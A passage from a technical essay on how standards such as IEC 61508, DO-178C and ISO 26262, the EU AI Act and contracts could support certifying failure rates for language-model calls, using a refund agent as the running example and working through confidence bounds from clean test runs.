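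The standard also assigns a SIL to the whole safety function, including the hardware that acts on the program's output, and the software inherits that level. The standard recommends methods for developing the software but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that it achieves the matching reliability. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) find this odd in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. They knew of very few cases in which someone had adequately demonstrated the reliability to an assessor, although they believe it should be routine.

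The draft scope of the next edition, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, still focuses on the whole safety function. A supplier may apply the standard to part of a function, but that part does not get a final safety integrity level (SIL) of its own.

Even the quantity in the low-demand column may differ from a failure rate per call. The standard defines it as mean unavailability, which a common textbook explains as the share of time the system cannot perform its function. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* notes that software can always be available and still give wrong answers. On this reading, a model that answers every request and gets 0.33% of them wrong would have a value of zero. However, a note to the definition also counts failures that the demand itself causes, and a wrong answer seems to be one. An assessor can avoid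 the ambiguity by writing out the event, for example "the next response orders a wrong payment".

### Clean tests as evidence

Part 7 of the standard has an annex on judging existing software by its record. In the IEC (2000) edition, the annex gives initial guidelines for operating systems, compilers and library components. Compliance with the standard does not require following the annex. Its main formula gives the usual upper bound on the probability of failure per demand, about 3/n at 95% confidence after n demands without a failure.

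The next table compares the annex's numbers with Ladkin and Littlewood's, both at 95% confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood calculate the numbers needed to show only that the probability is below the upper limit of each range.

| Level | Clean demands in the annex | Clean demands that show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 30,000 |

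The annex's figures are ten times higher because they are set for the strict end of each range of failure probabilities. It lists 30,000 demands without a failure for SIL 3, but 3,000 are enough to support a failure probability below 10⁻³.

The formula applies only if the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in use, the runs are independent with respect to the cause of a failure, and an adequate mechanism detects failures. It also requires more than 100 tests, with no failures. The specimen certificate for the refund call rests on 10,000 calls with 31 confirmed failures, so the formula could not support its main claim. The exact binomial bound allows for failures, but the annex does not cover that case.

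An assessor can also count demands from ordinary use, and may combine the records of several sites if they all run the identical version on similar inputs and have an effective system for reporting failures. A model supplier sees far more calls than any one shop, but most of its customers use different prompts, so their configurations differ. A company that sold one unchanged refund agent to a hundred shops would come closer to meeting these conditions, but it would have difficulty getting failures reported, because a customer who receives €36 instead of €24 has little reason to complain.

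The annex also describes a "complete test", which works less well for language models. It treats the program as an urn with N balls, each standing for one property that a run can test. After n random draws with replacement, the probability that at least one ball has never come up is approximately

N · e^(−n/N).

In the annex's example, a program with 4,000 properties has completed 75,000 suitable runs without a failure, so the probability that at least one property went untested is about 0.003%. But a language model can handle a property correctly once and still fail on it later. Each property comes up about 19 times in this example, and a model that fails 0.33% of the time on a given property would have a 94% chance of passing all 19.

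### Software that is proven in use

A separate specification in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) sets out when existing software may count as proven in use, but only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. The software needs a description that meets the standard's rules for requirements and records how people used it before. According to the specification, hidden internal states can change how software runs even when the recorded conditions are identical. IEC leaves product certification to independent bodies.

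Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case in which a client has logs of about 10⁸ hours of an operating system performing a function without failure, and wants to use the system at SIL 3. They object that one run lasts from start-up to shutdown, and that its input is everything the system received in between, which will probably never occur again. They conclude that the future use would have to contain exactly the same inputs as the log, which nobody could show.

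This is overstated, because a random sample supports a claim about the source it came from even if no input ever occurs twice, just as a poll tells us about voters nobody interviewed. The assessor has to show that future inputs will come from the same source. That is still hard for an operating system moved to a new machine, but easier for a call site whose traffic the company can record.

Their other examples show that a small difference between the old and new uses can matter. Some programs have a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never appears in the log but does occur in the new application, the software will fail there. In another case, developers assured assessors that their program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

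Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require the old and new input distributions to be identical, whereas the annex requires only a similar profile when combining sites. This difference matters more when the claimed failure rate is low. If a share d of the new inputs are of a kind missing from the log and the rest are distributed as before, the failure rate rises by at most d. A maintenance combination that occurs once in 10,000 demands can double a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, but it would add at most 0.01 percentage points to the refund call's 0.33%.

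They also require detecting every failure with no false alarms. No judge of a language model's letters would meet that condition. The specimen certificate instead measures the judge's error by reviewing flagged responses and estimating how many failures the judge missed, but the standard's formula has no term for that error.

According to the catalogue entries for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the draft third edition of part 7 revises the annex on "proven in use", with new explanations and examples. Voting on part 7 and on the general requirements is due to close on 13 November 2026. IEC has had the final text of the software part since June.

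### Whether software should have a failure rate

DO-178C, the 2011 guidance for airborne software in civil aviation, assigns each program a level according to how dangerous its failure would be, and the developer must meet that level's development and verification objectives. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes DO-178C's warning that a software level does not imply a failure rate. DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as a program's structure or how quickly testers find defects, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

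An aviation authority would therefore not accept a measured failure rate per call in place of those objectives. But the quoted criticism covers only predictions from development data, not experiments in which an assessor runs the finished program on random inputs and counts the failures.

Daniels and Tudor do reject such experiments for most software. The usual formulas treat each run as a coin toss with the same probability of failure, and they give several examples in which that is wrong:

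- A program adds one to a counter on every run, and the counter returns to zero after 65,535. The program passes 65,535 runs and fails on the next.
- A program mishandles 29 February. It starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, and fails the next day.
- A million copies of a program each run for an hour. This gives a million hours of experience, but no evidence that any copy will survive a second hour.

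After the counter's 65,535 clean runs, the usual formula gives an upper bound of 0.0046% on the failure rate. The long-run rate is one failure in 65,536 runs, or 0.0015%, so the bound is correct for a run picked at random. It is useless to a buyer who needs the next run to succeed, because that is the run that fails. The leap-day error is worse, because the test period contained no example of the input that causes it, just as a June log contains no Christmas returns.

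The first and third examples apply less to the refund call, because its input contains the whole history. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple safety interlock without stored state. With respect to stored state, a single call is more like that interlock than like an operating system. The main exceptions are the provider's caches and routing.

The two sides also agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Ladkin and Littlewood complain about developers who just "put in the numbers" from their logs, which they say generally won't work. They consider statistical evaluation valid if someone first establishes that its conditions hold. Daniels and Tudor think this is rarely possible, and see claims of very high reliability as the main danger.

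Daniels and Tudor's alternative is to develop software to demanding objectives and, where practicable, prove it correct. They report that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed under DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements. This record is impressive, but using it to support a development process is itself an inference from service history. It also excludes accidents in which the software met unsafe requirements, which is how Daniels and Tudor classify the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Tudor's company, D-RisQ, makes a formal verification tool that they present favourably in the paper.

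Engineers can trace a line of flight software to the requirement it implements, but they can't do this for a weight in a language model's neural network. Proving that the model will get every refund right isn't feasible either, so a measured failure rate is the only quantitative evidence available. The rates at issue are also far less demanding than those for flight control, so an error in the assumptions is less likely to invalidate the claim.

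### Assumptions that the buyer confirms

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, lets a supplier develop a component without knowing the specific vehicle it will go into. The standard calls this a "safety element out of context", and examples include a microcontroller or an operating system meant for many vehicles. The supplier assumes a use, derives requirements from it, and hands over the assumptions with the component. The manufacturer who builds the component into a car has to confirm that each assumption holds there. If one does not, either the car's design or the component must change.

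A supplier of refund models could use the same arrangement. It would state in its data sheet, for instance, that messages are in English, that at most 25% of them are fragments, and that class C makes up no more than 20% of calls. The marketplace, where 80% of messages are fragments, would have to report a mismatch before relying on the sheet. In the car industry this check is part of the safety work, but a buyer of a language model can easily overlook a footnote about test conditions.

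ISO 26262 would not accept a failure rate for a model call. Its numerical targets concern random hardware failures, such as a broken transistor. For software, it prescribes development and verification methods, as IEC 61508 largely does.

### Standards for artificial intelligence

Standards bodies are now extending functional safety to AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no binding requirements. It distinguishes three uses of AI: as part of a safety function, to control equipment that conventional safety functions guard, and as a tool for designing safety functions. A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to follow. BSI's description of the series covers the same three uses and gives details for machine learning. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft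 in 2026, and its ISO/IEC comment period ended on 11 April.

The new edition of IEC 61508 will refer to this work. Its draft scope sorts AI technology into three classes. Roughly, existing safety standards are sufficient for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no sufficient methods have yet been identified for class III. In BSI's draft of the general requirements, the standard applies to class I, and to class II together with the rules in TS 22440. For class III, it mentions only the hardware on which the software runs. The scope in BSI's draft of the software part names all three classes but is unclear about how class III is treated. A general-purpose language model probably belongs in class III, since no known set of methods establishes what it will do with an arbitrary text.

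That makes the conventional guard the most promising of the three uses. Suppose a fixed rule checks the sum and recipient of every refund against the order, and lets through fewer than one in 1,000 of the model's level 4 failures. The model produces about six such failures a year at the shop, so one would get past the rule about every 170 years. Without the guard, the assessor would have to show that the model fails on only 0.000005% of calls to get the same result, which takes about 60 million clean test calls. With the guard, 60,000 clean calls would support a rate of 0.005% for the model, and 3,000 blocked test payments would support the one in 1,000 for the rule, each with 95% confidence. The figure for the rule is of little use unless the test payments resemble the model's real mistakes.

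ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 standard, covers the quality of AI systems more generally. It lists characteristics for describing a system, such as correctness and robustness, and acknowledges that some rate of error is to be expected. It gives buyers and suppliers a shared vocabulary but does not set an acceptable error rate.

### Declared accuracy in European law

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a published number. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to supply instructions for use that state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The refund agent would not normally be a high-risk system, but a system that assesses a person's creditworthiness would.

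The duty falls on the provider of the finished system, who knows its purpose and can test it in that setting, and so avoids the component supplier's dilemma. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, and it does not require the declared number to be a confidence bound. A provider could therefore report 99.67% correct decisions from either 300 test cases or 30,000. With one failure in 300 cases, the observed failure rate is about 0.33%, but its 95% upper bound is about 1.6%. For most high-risk uses the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a declared accuracy need not come from an independent assessor.

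### Warranties and availability

Software contracts have traditionally promised little about correct results. In 2007, the National Research Council found that the consumer licences of Apple and Adobe supplied products "as is" and disclaimed all warranties, while Google's offered "no warranties whatsoever". Microsoft guaranteed for 90 days that a program would perform substantially as its accompanying materials described. None of these terms would help a shop that received a wrong refund amount.

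Buyers of hosted services often get a promise of availability, which covers unanswered requests but not wrong answers. If a provider guarantees to answer 99.9% of requests, the shop can expect at most ten of its 10,000 monthly calls to go unanswered. A request still counts as answered when the response orders €36 instead of €24, so the provider could keep this promise even if the model got every sum wrong.

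A shop and a supplier could agree on a correctness guarantee instead, but they would have to decide who bears the burden of proof. For example, they might guarantee a failure rate below 0.6% and check it with 10,000 independent, correctly judged calls.

| Failures in 10,000 calls | What the result supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Up to 47 | The supplier has kept the guarantee |
| 48 to 73 | Neither side can prove its case |
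| 74 or more | The supplier has broken the guarantee |

If the shop has to prove a breach, tests of a model with a true failure rate of 0.7% will fail to prove one about two times out of three. If the supplier has to prove compliance, a model with a true failure rate of only 0.5% will pass little more than one test out of three. The guarantee's value to each side therefore depends heavily on who has the burden of proof under the contract.

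An insurer would need to know the size of the losses as well as their frequency. If a level 4 failure costs the shop €400 on average, the expected loss at the true rate of 0.005% is €200 a month. The specimen certificate supports only an upper bound of 0.04%, and an insurer who used that bound to price the policy would expect losses of €1,600 a month. The shop could lower the premium by paying for more test calls or by adding a payment limit that caps each loss. The limit would also protect the insurer against the largest risk in the policy, which is that a single fault or a fraudster's wording produces the same wrong payment hundreds of times.

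### The nearest existing form

Of these schemes, a proven-in-use claim with the statistical annex of IEC 61508 comes closest to a certificate for a model call. It ties a failure rate to an identical software version, a comparable use, a working system for detecting failures and a count of demands, and an independent body can check all four. But it is meant for safety functions, and its formula requires a record with no failures. It also provides no way to correct for a judge's mistakes or to recalculate the result for a buyer with a different mix of inputs.

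The necessary statistics already exist and could be combined with the car industry's rule that the buyer must confirm the supplier's assumptions. A certification body could offer such a service without waiting for a new law. Until one does, the shop and its supplier can write the terms into an ordinary contract if they also specify the judge, the number of calls and who has the burden of proof.
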